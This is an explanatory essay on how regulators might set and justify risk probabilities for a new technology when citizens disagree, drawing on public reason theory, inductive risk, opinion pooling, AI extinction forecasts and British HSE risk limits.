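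Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) conclude in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* that Rawls's theory contains no adequate defence of giving science this privileged position. Part of the difficulty is that being reasonable in Rawls's sense is partly a moral quality, a readiness to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, as Kappel (2017) points out in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*. Someone can have that quality and still distrust epidemiologists. Telling her that science is our best source of knowledge won't help, because that is what she doubts. Her distrust may even be sensible. Ward and Creel quote Jønch-Clausen and Kappel's warning that scientists sometimes reach a consensus because of political influence, prejudice or pressure from industry.

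### When only the facts are in dispute

Kappel's examples of factual disputes are climate policy and European rules on genetically modified crops. In a 2010 survey, 59% of people in the European Union disagreed that genetically modified food was safe for them and their families, although Kappel says no regulator or scientific study had documented a danger. Governments restricted the crops partly because of these fears.

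Kappel isolates the problem by imagining a society divided into Affirmers, who firmly believe some factual claim, and Deniers, who firmly reject it. The two groups share the same values, so they would choose the same policy if they agreed about the fact. They have argued for a long time, and each group can explain to its own satisfaction how the other went wrong.

For Kappel, a legitimate decision is one that people have some moral reason to respect even when they think it mistaken. A test of legitimacy therefore can't simply be a test of correctness. It has to pick out at least one option, and people on both sides have to be able to agree which option that is. It must also have some connection with getting the facts right, or there would be little more reason to respect the result than the toss of a coin. Kappel tries eight tests and finds a problem with each. Applied to Ana and Ben, they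 come out like this:

| The government acts on | Problem |
|---|---|
| The true value of p | Ana and Ben can't agree what it is |
| The most rational belief about p | Each thinks their own belief is the rational one |
| Any reasonable belief about p | Both 0.5% and 3% qualify, so no policy follows |
| The highest-ranked policy they have in common | With only two options, each ranks a different one first |
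| Only the facts they share | It ignores the fact that matters most |
| The figure a majority votes for | The losers will think the majority incompetent |
| The figure experts recommend | Ana and Ben trust different experts |
| Whatever figure elected politicians choose | The politicians may choose a bad one |

Acting only on shared facts is close to Rawls's rule, and Kappel uses climate change to show what is wrong with it. If citizens set aside everything they dispute about the climate, they may end up with a policy that half of them expect to be catastrophic. It's hard to see why those people should feel bound by it.

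Kappel thinks some tests can work in some cases. Experts can settle a question when both sides recognise their expertise, and a society might use different tests for different problems, or choose the least bad one available. His requirement of agreement seems rather strict. People often accept a court's verdict they disagree with, and they don't first need to agree that the judge was likely to be right. His example also involves two groups that have already made up their minds, whereas most people have no firm opinion about how likely a new technology is to fail. It may therefore be easier to get them to agree on a procedure before a release than after years of argument.

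Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, proposes that a factual claim may serve as a public reason if and only if experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions have reached a consensus on it. He concedes that some sincere, well-informed citizens will reject this standard, but defends keeping it because the philosophical case for it is good, a position he calls dogmatism. This position gives up on satisfying everyone, and so loses much of the appeal of public justification, but the alternative is to let any sincere doubt about vaccines or the climate block a policy.

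Ward and Creel object that consensus is the wrong test. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had good reason to require masks before scientists agreed about how well they worked. Tobacco companies paid researchers to keep the link between smoking and lung cancer looking doubtful, and officials were right not to wait for that doubt to disappear. Scientists can also agree too soon, for instance about a profitable drug that its manufacturer paid them to study. Kappel's condition that the institutions must function well would exclude some of these cases. It also lets Ben dispute whether a field that depends on the company for money and access is functioning well.

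For a new technology, experts may agree only on the range. A government that follows Kappel could tell both Ana and Ben that p is between 0.1% and 5%, and could dismiss anyone who insists on zero or 50%, but it would have no public reason for choosing 0.5% over 3%.

### Values inside the estimate

The discussion so far has kept facts and values separate, with scientists estimating p and citizens deciding how much risk to accept. The argument from inductive risk is meant to show that this separation can't be complete. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when drawing a general conclusion from limited evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

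Suppose that wrongly calling a product safe would cost L, and wrongly calling it unsafe would cost G. Write q for the probability, on the evidence, that it is unsafe. Calling it safe then has the lower expected cost when

q × L < (1 − q) × G, or in other words when q < G / (G + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a scientist can call the product safe once it is more likely than not to be safe. If L is 50 and G is 1, she can call it safe only when q is below 1/51, or about 1.96%, which is also the break-even point of the invented release. A scientist who simply announces that a product is safe has therefore applied a limit on acceptable risk, whether she meant to or not.

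She could avoid this by reporting q and letting other people decide what counts as safe. But she faces similar choices before she has a number to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of toxicologists studying dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. As Badano explains, many of their slides of rat livers showed only borderline signs of a cancerous lesion, and the toxicologists had to classify each slide as cancerous or not. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous, and the evidence alone doesn't settle whether to count them.

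The same thing could happen with the invented release. Say the company runs 1,000 trials, of which 4 go clearly wrong and 11 are borderline. If the trials are a fair guide to p, it is 0.4% if only the clear failures count and 1.5% if the borderline cases count too. Ana's complaint against a ban is stronger than Ben's complaint against the release at 0.4%, but weaker at 1.5%. Whoever classified those 11 trials has therefore also decided whose complaint prevails, even though nobody has fudged the data.

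Philosophers of science most commonly answer that scientists should make such choices using the values of the citizens they serve. The company could ask a representative group how to treat the borderline trials, which would at least stop the engineers from using their own preferences. But citizens can have bad values. Badano recalls that medical researchers in the United States were slow to study AIDS, and that activists blamed indifference to gay men. If most citizens shared that indifference, scientists who deferred to them would have been just as slow. Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, draws on a feminist account of public reason that requires the reasons behind scientific advice to be free of prejudice and also to support rules and procedures that protect people from domination.

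Badano thinks scientists who advise governments should use public reasons. They may draw on any conception of justice that treats citizens as free and equal, doesn't depend on a particular religion or philosophy, and gives basic rights and opportunities priority over the general good. For example, an adviser on genetically modified crops should ignore the belief that such crops violate the natural order, but may consider whether they would give a few companies too much power over farming. Researchers who don't advise governments need only be open about their value judgements.

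One of Badano's examples shows how much can depend on such a principle. In a study of university science and engineering departments, 47.2% of the men and 41% of the women stayed in their posts. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a test gives a p-value below 0.05. One suitable test gives 0.047 and another exactly 0.05, so whether the study found a disparity depends on the choice of test and on how one treats a borderline result. Badano thinks an adviser should report a disparity, because missing real discrimination would deny women equal opportunity, while a false alarm would mainly waste public money.

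Likewise, he says that advisers on dioxins should give some priority to public health over costs to industry. The principle is less useful when the interests on both sides are similar. If the invented system would help doctors treat Ana's illness, her health has to be weighed against Ben's, and advisers with equally reasonable views of justice could classify the borderline trials differently. Badano accepts this and expects advisory committees to vote on some questions.

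Ward and Creel recommend hedging, which means qualifying a claim until people with different standards can all accept it. They imagine researchers who test a drug for Parkinson's disease on rodents. Some would infer that it slows the disease in people, and others wouldn't trust an inference from rodents to humans, but all of them can accept that it slows the disease in rodents by four to six weeks. In Ward and Creel's view, shared standards of evaluation must support the claim, even if people disagree about the claim itself. Badano and Bonotti, in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, call reasons supported in this way accessible, and argue that science can meet a demand for accessible reasons more easily than a demand for reasons that everyone shares.

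In the invented case, the company could report 4 clear failures and 11 borderline ones, and explain that 0.4% and 1.5% come from two ways of counting them. Ana and Ben could both accept that statement. It would also help prevent double caution, because a regulator who sees both figures won't add a safety margin to a figure that already includes one.

Hedging has limits. The philosopher Gregor Betz hoped that scientists could keep values out of science entirely by hedging their claims until they were as certain as "coal burns". Ward and Creel reply that such claims would rarely be useful. A forecast that the average surface temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century may be beyond dispute, but nobody can plan with it. Heavy hedging can also make a report too complicated for non-experts to follow. And a hedged estimate leaves the disputed choice to an official,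 who still has to say yes or no. Ward and Creel think officials should make that choice, since governments can postpone a decision or put it to a vote. That seems right for the 11 borderline trials. But engineers make hundreds of smaller choices that no report could list, and those still require a principle like Badano's.

### Should the public's own sense of risk count?

An official who has to choose a figure within the range could follow public opinion. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on why lay people and experts disagree. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) cites a survey in which 37% of American adults thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists.

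Psychologists have two main explanations for gaps like this. According to the bounded rationality theory, people rely on mental shortcuts that sometimes mislead them. For instance, they judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that governments should respond to people's values but not to their blunders, and should leave the estimates to experts.

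According to the theory of cultural cognition, developed by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues, people interpret evidence in ways that protect their group's outlook. In one of Kahan's experiments, participants read a table of results from an invented study and had to work out what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the right answer suited their politics, and very little or not at all if it didn't. So more careful thought doesn't always bring people closer to the experts. Kahan infers that governments should treat perceptions of risk much as they treat values.

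Christiansen and Hallsson reject that inference. They think a democracy need not respond to beliefs that contradict facts science has established, even if those beliefs express someone's outlook. But they also find a gap in Sunstein's view. If the evidence supports only a range, such as a yearly risk of death from pesticides between one in two million and one in a million, experts have no special authority to choose a point within it. Public perceptions of risk may help to make that choice.

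On this view, Ben's 3% could count because it is within the range of 0.1% to 5%, but a neighbour's 20% could not. However, an objection doesn't always reflect a different estimate of p. Ben might accept Ana's 0.5% and still oppose the release because he thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than she does. If he values the loss at 300 units instead of 50, the expected gain for a user is 1 − 301 × 0.005, or about −0.5. Better evidence about p won't remove this disagreement, because it is about values.

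Christiansen and Hallsson think that, ideally, policy should follow the preferences people would have if they believed the facts. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so Sunstein would estimate them from what people pay to avoid risks, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. But the same mental shortcuts probably affect those choices too. And if cultural cognition is at work, asking the public to choose within the range may only show which political group is larger. That could be a fair way to decide, but it gives Ben no reason to think 0.5% is accurate.

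### When the stakes are high

The government may not need to satisfy both Ana and Ben. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whether someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct should want the state to enforce only laws that it can justify to all reasonable people. Such a rule would prevent many mistakes, because if some reasonable people object to a law, there is a fair chance they are right. Many moral theories also include a presumption against coercion, and no plausible theory includes one in favour of it.

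But the rule would also block some good laws. Suppose a tax on meat would prevent a vast amount of animal suffering, and some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Anyone who thinks there is a serious chance these people are wrong has to weigh their objection against a possible moral disaster. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that public justification is an important consideration that very high stakes can override. It counts for more when more people object to a law, and when their objections are stronger.

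Their argument is about moral disagreement, but something similar seems to hold for a disputed probability. Suppose a regulator thinks p is either 5% or 0.1%, with credence q in the higher figure. The expected gain for each user is then 0.95 − 2.5q, which is negative if q is above 38%, the same threshold as under Hurwicz's rule. If coercing people who reasonably disagree does moral harm equivalent to 0.3 units per person, the regulator should ban the release only if q is above 50%. But if the catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 units instead of 50, the same moral harm raises the threshold only from about 2% to 3.3%, so the objections of reasonable people hardly affect the result when the stakes are that high.

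That makes a ban much easier to justify, which some readers will see as a reason to distrust the method. The regulator's q is one more probability that someone might reasonably reject, and she needs a smaller q to justify a ban when the imagined catastrophe is larger.

### The case against acting on estimates of AI extinction

One worry behind Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for AI as Normal Technology is that if extinction is bad enough, any probability above zero seems to justify almost any restriction. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. It therefore matters a great deal whether the probability has a sound basis.

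Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on AI, such as a ban on releasing models for anyone to download and modify, burden particular people and companies, who can fairly ask why. A forecaster could justify a risk estimate with past frequencies, a reliable model, or her own judgement backed by a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can support an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

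They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high figures. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who greatly exaggerates a rare danger is penalized very little. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to report a figure near the top of her range.

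Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. Their argument is persuasive against treating one forecaster's 10% as sufficient grounds for a ban, but weaker against restrictions in general. A reader replies in a comment below the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that, as Narayanan and Kapoor also say, they would probably make extinction more likely. The reader adds that good policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

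### Who has to justify the number?

Ben can add that the company wants to expose him to a danger and relies on the claim that p is low. A sceptic who rejects every estimate also rejects the company's, and evidence that can't show that p is above 1% may be equally unable to show that it is below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor expressly leave private decisions aside and say that the burden of proof is on people who want the state to restrict freedom. So if public justification applies only to state coercion, the government has to justify a ban to Ana and the company, but nobody has to justify the release to Ben.

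Philosophers disagree about whether the demand for public justification applies only to state power. Barrett and Schmidt note that Rawls required it only for basic justice and constitutional essentials, while Jonathan Quong extends it to all laws, Gerald Gaus to social norms, and Jeremy Waldron to every aspect of the social world. Scanlon's contractualism and Forst's right to justification also cover private conduct. The reasons given for limiting state power seem to apply to some private acts too. If coercing people on grounds they can reasonably reject is disrespectful, exposing them to a possible catastrophe on such grounds seems disrespectful as well. Still, most private acts don't need a justification that everyone could accept. A baker, for example, doesn't have to prove to the whole town that a new oven is safe. The demand is more plausible when the possible harm is grave and the people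 exposed can't avoid it.

Another problem with the narrow view is that the state is involved even when it permits a release. Kappel says that a government that loosened its rules on genetically modified crops would still be acting, because it would be replacing one set of coercive rules with another. If the state allows the invented release, its police will stop Ben from entering the company's building to switch the system off, and its courts will decide whether he can sue. If the legislature also shields the company from lawsuits because it believes p is tiny, it restricts Ben's freedom because of a low estimate. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own principle, it must then justify that estimate to him, and they accept that anyone who based restrictions on low estimates should face the same scrutiny.

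Treating everything as state coercion would go too far, and someone could object that this argument does so, leaving no presumption in favour of liberty. Threatening to punish a company for releasing a product is different from failing to stop it, and many moral theories treat the difference as important. But those theories usually also distinguish between harming people and failing to help them, and that distinction favours Ben, since the company would be acting on him.

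Much therefore depends on what counts as the default. Many public reason liberals set a low bar, under which a law passes if every reasonable person thinks it is better than nothing, so any reasonable person who prefers the default can block it. If "nothing" means that the system stays unreleased, Ben can reject any release, because he has no gain to offset his expected loss of 50p, however small p is. If "nothing" means that no law prevents the release, Ana can reject any ban, because she thinks p is 0.5% and would lose an expected 0.745 units.

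Neither default is acceptable as a general policy. If the absence of a release always counted as the default, bystanders could veto almost every new product, including vaccines and cars. If the absence of a law always counted as the default, a company could release anything whose danger was hard to measure, and would have a reason not to measure it. It makes more sense to ask which general rule for releases Ana and Ben could both accept. Ben uses many products that put Ana at slight risk, so he would do badly under a rule that banned them all. Ana is a bystander to other companies' releases, so she has reason to want those companies to have good grounds for their risk estimates.

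A rule of that kind could require a company to publish its evidence and wait for outsiders to check it before release, with a longer wait when more people are exposed. It needn't ban anything until someone has shown that p is high. Ana could object to the delay, especially if she needs the system for her health. But she would usually lose much less from a delay than from a ban, and on Barrett and Schmidt's graded view a weaker objection counts less against a law. The government could answer her objection without first deciding whether p is 0.5% or 3%.

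## Can differing probabilities be combined into one that everyone should accept?

Outside checks may narrow the gap between Ana's 0.5% and Ben's 3%, but they probably won't close it. A regulator could then try pooling, which means using a rule to combine their probabilities into one. This seems fair because everyone's opinion counts, and it saves the regulator from deciding who is right. But different pooling rules can give opposite answers about the same release.

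### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of people's probabilities, sometimes giving more weight to those who are more competent. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will disappear by 2030. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50%. If the third, who doesn't work directly on polio, gets half as much weight as each of the others, it is 46%.

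Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For a yes-or-no question, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't.

Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe from the invented release at 0.1%, and an equally qualified expert puts it at 5%:

linear pooling: (0.1% + 5%) / 2 = 2.55%

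geometric pooling: odds of √(1/999 × 1/19) ≈ 1/138, which is a probability of about 0.72%

Like the two midpoints of the company's range, these figures fall on opposite sides of the 1.96% break-even point, so the regulator would block the release under the first rule and allow it under the second. She therefore has to justify the pooling rule as well as her choice of experts.

The main attraction of linear pooling is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give to that event. Dietrich and List (2014) call this eventwise independence in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. They report a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear rules both have this property and leave unanimous opinions unchanged.

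Eventwise independence stops people from changing the answer to one question by adding another. Suppose the regulator also asks whether a safe system would sell well. The optimistic expert is 98% sure it would, and the worried one is 98% sure it wouldn't. If the regulator pools all three outcomes (catastrophe, safe and popular, safe and unpopular) geometrically, the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.72% to about 2.5%, and she has to block the release even though neither expert has changed their mind about the danger. The linear average stays at 2.55%.

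Geometric pooling has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If everyone receives the same new evidence, the pooled probability is the same whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely for a system that will cause a catastrophe as for one that won't. If the two experts update first, they move to about 1% and 34.5%, and the linear average is 17.7%. If the regulator averages before updating, she gets 20.7%. Geometric pooling gives 6.8% either way. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone can influence the result by choosing when to disclose evidence.

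The only pooling rules that have both properties and also preserve unanimous opinions are those that always adopt the same person's probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is worth having. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one who thought it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday and one who thought it very unlikely. When they learn that it did win, the first has the better record and should get more weight from then on. The 20.7% makes sense in the same way. The regulator would get it by averaging the updated probabilities with 59% of the weight on the worried expert, whose higher estimate had implied that an alarming result was more likely.

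Geometric pooling also gives very confident people a lot of influence. If the optimist had said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the geometric figure would fall from 0.72% to about 0.0007%, while the linear one would hardly change. That might be right if the optimist has excellent evidence, but not if he has overlooked a flaw in his model.

Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best use of the evidence. Geometric pooling suits people who interpret the same information differently. When people have separate information, neither average is right, even if their probabilities agree. Suppose two experts both say 1.5%. If each started at 5% and lowered it because of independent evidence, the combined probability should be about 0.44%. If each started at 0.5% and raised it because of such evidence, it should be about 4.4%. Either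 average would give 1.5% in both cases. The regulator therefore needs to know how the experts reached their figures before she can combine them properly.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

People usually differ in their values as well as their probabilities. A regulator might hope to combine the values into one scale and the probabilities into one figure, choose the option with the highest expected utility, and never overrule a preference that everyone shares. She can do this with linear pooling if everyone has the same values. Elkin and Pettigrew report that no other standard pooling rule always respects unanimous preferences in that case.

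If values differ too, the project fails. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, give a version with these assumptions:

- Every individual has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility, and so does society.
- For each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference.
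- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.

It follows that everyone whose interests get any weight must have the same probabilities. If all their probabilities differ, society has to adopt one person's values and probabilities and ignore everybody else's.

Suppose Ana and Ben bet on whether a machine will fail. She will pay him 60 units if it does, and he will pay her 1 unit if it doesn't. Ana puts the probability of failure at 0.5% and Ben puts it at 3%, so she expects to gain 0.695 units and he expects to gain 0.83. Both would still want the bet if each had to pay a bookmaker 0.1 units, but the fees would leave them 0.2 units worse off in total whether or not the machine fails. A planner who respects unanimous preferences would have to approve the bet with these fees, while one who adds up Ana's and Ben's utilities would have to reject it, whatever probability she uses.

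Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the unanimity requirement. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so fighting makes sense for him only if he thinks his probability of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so they can't both be right. Their disagreement about the facts offsets their opposite interests and produces an agreement known as spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't treat this agreement as a justification for the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

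They propose a weaker condition, that society should be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities of their possible outcomes. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

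So the regulator has a principled reason to use linear pooling, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Without further conditions, it even allows her to give one person all the weight. A weighted average of Ana's 0.5% and Ben's 3% is above 1.96% only if Ben gets more than about 58% of the weight.

Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", where people agree on a probability only because they have different private information. For example, the two experts who both went up to 1.5% might support the release at that figure, but they would oppose it if they shared their evidence and arrived at 4.4%.

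### What does consent show?

The same problem affects consent. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that trade based on different tastes is generally desirable because tastes can't be wrong, but that when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, somebody may be mistaken. Besides unanimous preference for an option, they require that some single set of probabilities, if everyone held it, would make the option attractive to all.

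Suppose a company wants to install a machine near Ben's house. If it works, the company gains 1 unit and Ben loses 1 unit because of the noise. If it fails, Ben loses 50 units, and the company promises to pay him 100. Ben thinks the probability of failure is 3%, so he expects to gain 0.53 units and signs. The company thinks it is 0.5%, so it expects to gain 0.495 units and signs too. But Ben should sign only if the probability is above 1.96%, and the company only if it is below 0.99%, so there is no single probability at which both should sign.

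Ben's consent still matters, because he can hardly complain that the company ignored his wishes. But he signed because he thinks the machine is fairly likely to fail, so his consent is not evidence that it is safe.

By contrast, Ben would have reason to accept a flat payment of 0.8 units, with no compensation for failure and no noise, at any probability below 1.6%. The company would have reason to offer it at any probability below 20%. If Ben thought the risk was 1% and the company thought it was 0.1%, their disagreement wouldn't undermine the deal, because both would accept it at either figure.

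### In everyone's interest, under which description?

Mahtani's point about descriptions, which the philosopher Caspar Hare has also made, applies even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Suppose a regulator is assessing a system that will benefit 99% of people by 1 unit each and harm the other 1%, who have a heart condition, by 50 units each. Nobody knows who has the condition, so if she assesses each person by name, she finds an expected gain of 0.49 units for everyone. If she instead divides the same people into those with the condition and those without it, she finds a loss of 50 units for each person in the first group. A thousand people might all consent to the system, but about ten of them would refuse if they knew they had the condition.

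Mahtani's requirement that an option be better under every description protects those ten people. But it may be too strict, because "whoever the system harms" is also a description, and almost any risky policy is bad for the people who fit it. Steuwer's view would exclude that description when the harm is a matter of chance but still count "the people with the heart condition", which seems right.

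The catastrophe in the invented release raises less of a problem, because it would hit everybody, however the regulator described them.

### Doing without a common probability

The regulator may not need a single probability if the same decision is best under every reasonable one. The duel is an easy case because the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5. The total is −4 whoever wins, so someone who adds up the two men's utilities can oppose the duel without knowing who is the better shot.

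*Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a "belief-neutral" criterion, proposed by Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues, that ranks one policy above another only if the first is better under every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs. It often cannot rank two policies. A user's expected gain from the invented release is 0.745 at Ana's probability of 0.5% and −0.53 at Ben's 3%, so the criterion ranks neither release nor a ban above the other.

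Danan and colleagues show when the regulator can use a narrower range. They let each party have a range of plausible probabilities and count a preference as unambiguous if it holds across the whole range. In their example, France puts the probability of 4°C of warming under a certain policy between 10% and 50%, while Britain puts it between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission must respect every unambiguous preference the two governments share, it can use only probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%. A weaker principle applies only to options whose possible outcomes both governments value in the same way. It lets the Commission use anything from 10% to 60%, and it still gives guidance if the two ranges don't overlap.

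Suppose Ana finds any value of p from 0.1% to 1.5% plausible, and Ben any value from 1% to 5%. Their ranges overlap between 1% and 1.5%. If nine people in ten will use the system, the average expected gain is 0.9 − 50.9p, which is positive throughout the overlap, so the regulator can allow the release. If only half will use it, the average is 0.5 − 50.5p, which is negative throughout, so she should block it. Ana and Ben don't have to agree on p in either case.

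However, using the overlap rewards people for claiming to be precise. If Ana insisted on exactly 1.2%, the regulator would have to use 1.2% or give Ana's interests no weight. Ben would lose influence by being honest about how little he knows. The approach also has its own impossibility results. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a counterpart of the unanimity principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even when everyone has the same set of probabilities.

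The regulator may do better to look for another option. Suppose a further test would catch nine out of ten systems that would cause a catastrophe and would never reject a safe one, but the delay would cost Ana 0.05 units. With equal weight on Ana and Ben, their combined expected gains are:

| Decision | If p is 0.5% | If p is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.495 | −2.03 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
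| Test, then release if the system passes | 0.895 | 0.62 |

Testing first is the best option at both probabilities, so Ana and Ben can support it without settling their disagreement about p. They still need to agree that the test is good enough, and Ben and the specialists he trusts may not believe that it catches 90% of dangerous systems. But even at Ben's 3%, testing is better than never releasing the system as long as the test catches at least about 70% of dangerous systems. The company could give him some evidence of that by letting his specialists run the test on systems with faults that the specialists have planted themselves.

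## How did regulators and scientists set the numbers for earlier technologies?

Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft have had to decide how much risk is too much without waiting for people like Ana and Ben to agree. The figures below come from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the aviation authorities. The figures are in different units, so nobody can rank them by size alone.

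| Harm | Figure | Unit | Comparison behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (UK) | 1 in 1,000 | per person per year | The riskiest jobs that large groups of people do |
| Death of a member of the public from a large industrial plant (UK) | 1 in 10,000 | per person per year | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| Prompt death of a neighbour in a reactor accident (US) | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | per person per year | Everyday accidents |
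| Large-scale core melt (US) | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor per year | None of its own; it backs up the goals on deaths |
| One type of catastrophic system failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion | per flight-hour | Past accident rates |

### What British regulators thought people would tolerate

The British limits originated in a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that experts, Parliament and the public could respond. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It published all the comments it received, a second inquiry examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992.

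HSE first found that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. It then reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. HSE added that this lower figure, 1 in 10,000, happened to match the average person's annual risk of dying in a traffic accident.

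These comparisons make the numbers easier to grasp but only partly justify them. HSE didn't explain why the ratio should be ten rather than five or fifty. And the risks miners tolerated may reflect how few other jobs they could find, which would be a poor reason for telling anyone else that a similar risk is reasonable.

Michael Barnes led the second inquiry, into the proposed Hinkley Point C station, and wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general maximum but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because their designers could broadly achieve it. A neighbour of an old chemical works may therefore face a risk ten times the benchmark for a neighbour of a new reactor. A contractualist could defend that difference, since whether an objection is reasonable depends partly on how much meeting it would burden others.

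HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. It applies the same reasoning about cost to new housing near chemical plants. Because refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer, HSE generally advises against a significant development if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, as broadly acceptable.

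The upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE says that public concern about a hazard often matters much more than the limits, and that its figures are guidelines to apply with common sense.

In HSE's framework, a risk is tolerable if society as a whole is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, even if those benefits go to people other than those exposed. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby for the sake of others further away. But HSE would normally rule out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, however large its benefits, so many small gains can't outweigh one person's very high risk.

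In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) derives a stricter test from contractualism, under which risky activities may go ahead only in ways that leave nobody with a negative expected value. Ben gains nothing from the invented release, so he could veto it under this test but not under HSE's. Morgan-Knapp worries that the stricter test would prohibit almost every industry, and considers asking instead whether a whole social practice of taking risks is to each person's advantage.

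HSE also protects individuals by usually assessing the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed position, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to a reactor. This resembles Scanlon's use of the generic reasons of people in a given position. If an employer periodically replaced the workers on a dangerous machine, each worker would face less risk and, on the ex ante view, have a weaker complaint, even though the machine was no safer. But the risk to HSE's hypothetical worker, who stays in the job, would not change.

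HSE proposed that a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure came from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After safety improvements and a discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Elected politicians had at least taken responsibility for that risk, which they do not do when experts choose a figure among themselves.

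### As far as reasonably practicable

British law requires a company to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when the risk is already below the limit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") quotes the Court of Appeal's explanation of the phrase in a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a safety measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

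Suppose a new valve would reduce the annual risk of death for each of 1,000 neighbours by 1 in 100,000, and would last ten years. Over that time it would prevent 0.1 expected deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, so the benefit is worth £100,000 before any discounting. A valve that cost £150,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule the company would probably still have to fit it, but could refuse to fit one that cost £10 million.

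Gross disproportion has no exact threshold. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to judge it, and that the ratio of cost to benefit can be higher when the risk is greater. Under its own guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, doesn't consider whether a company can afford a measure. In most industries HSE avoids the calculation by starting from established good practice, which doesn't yet exist for a new technology.

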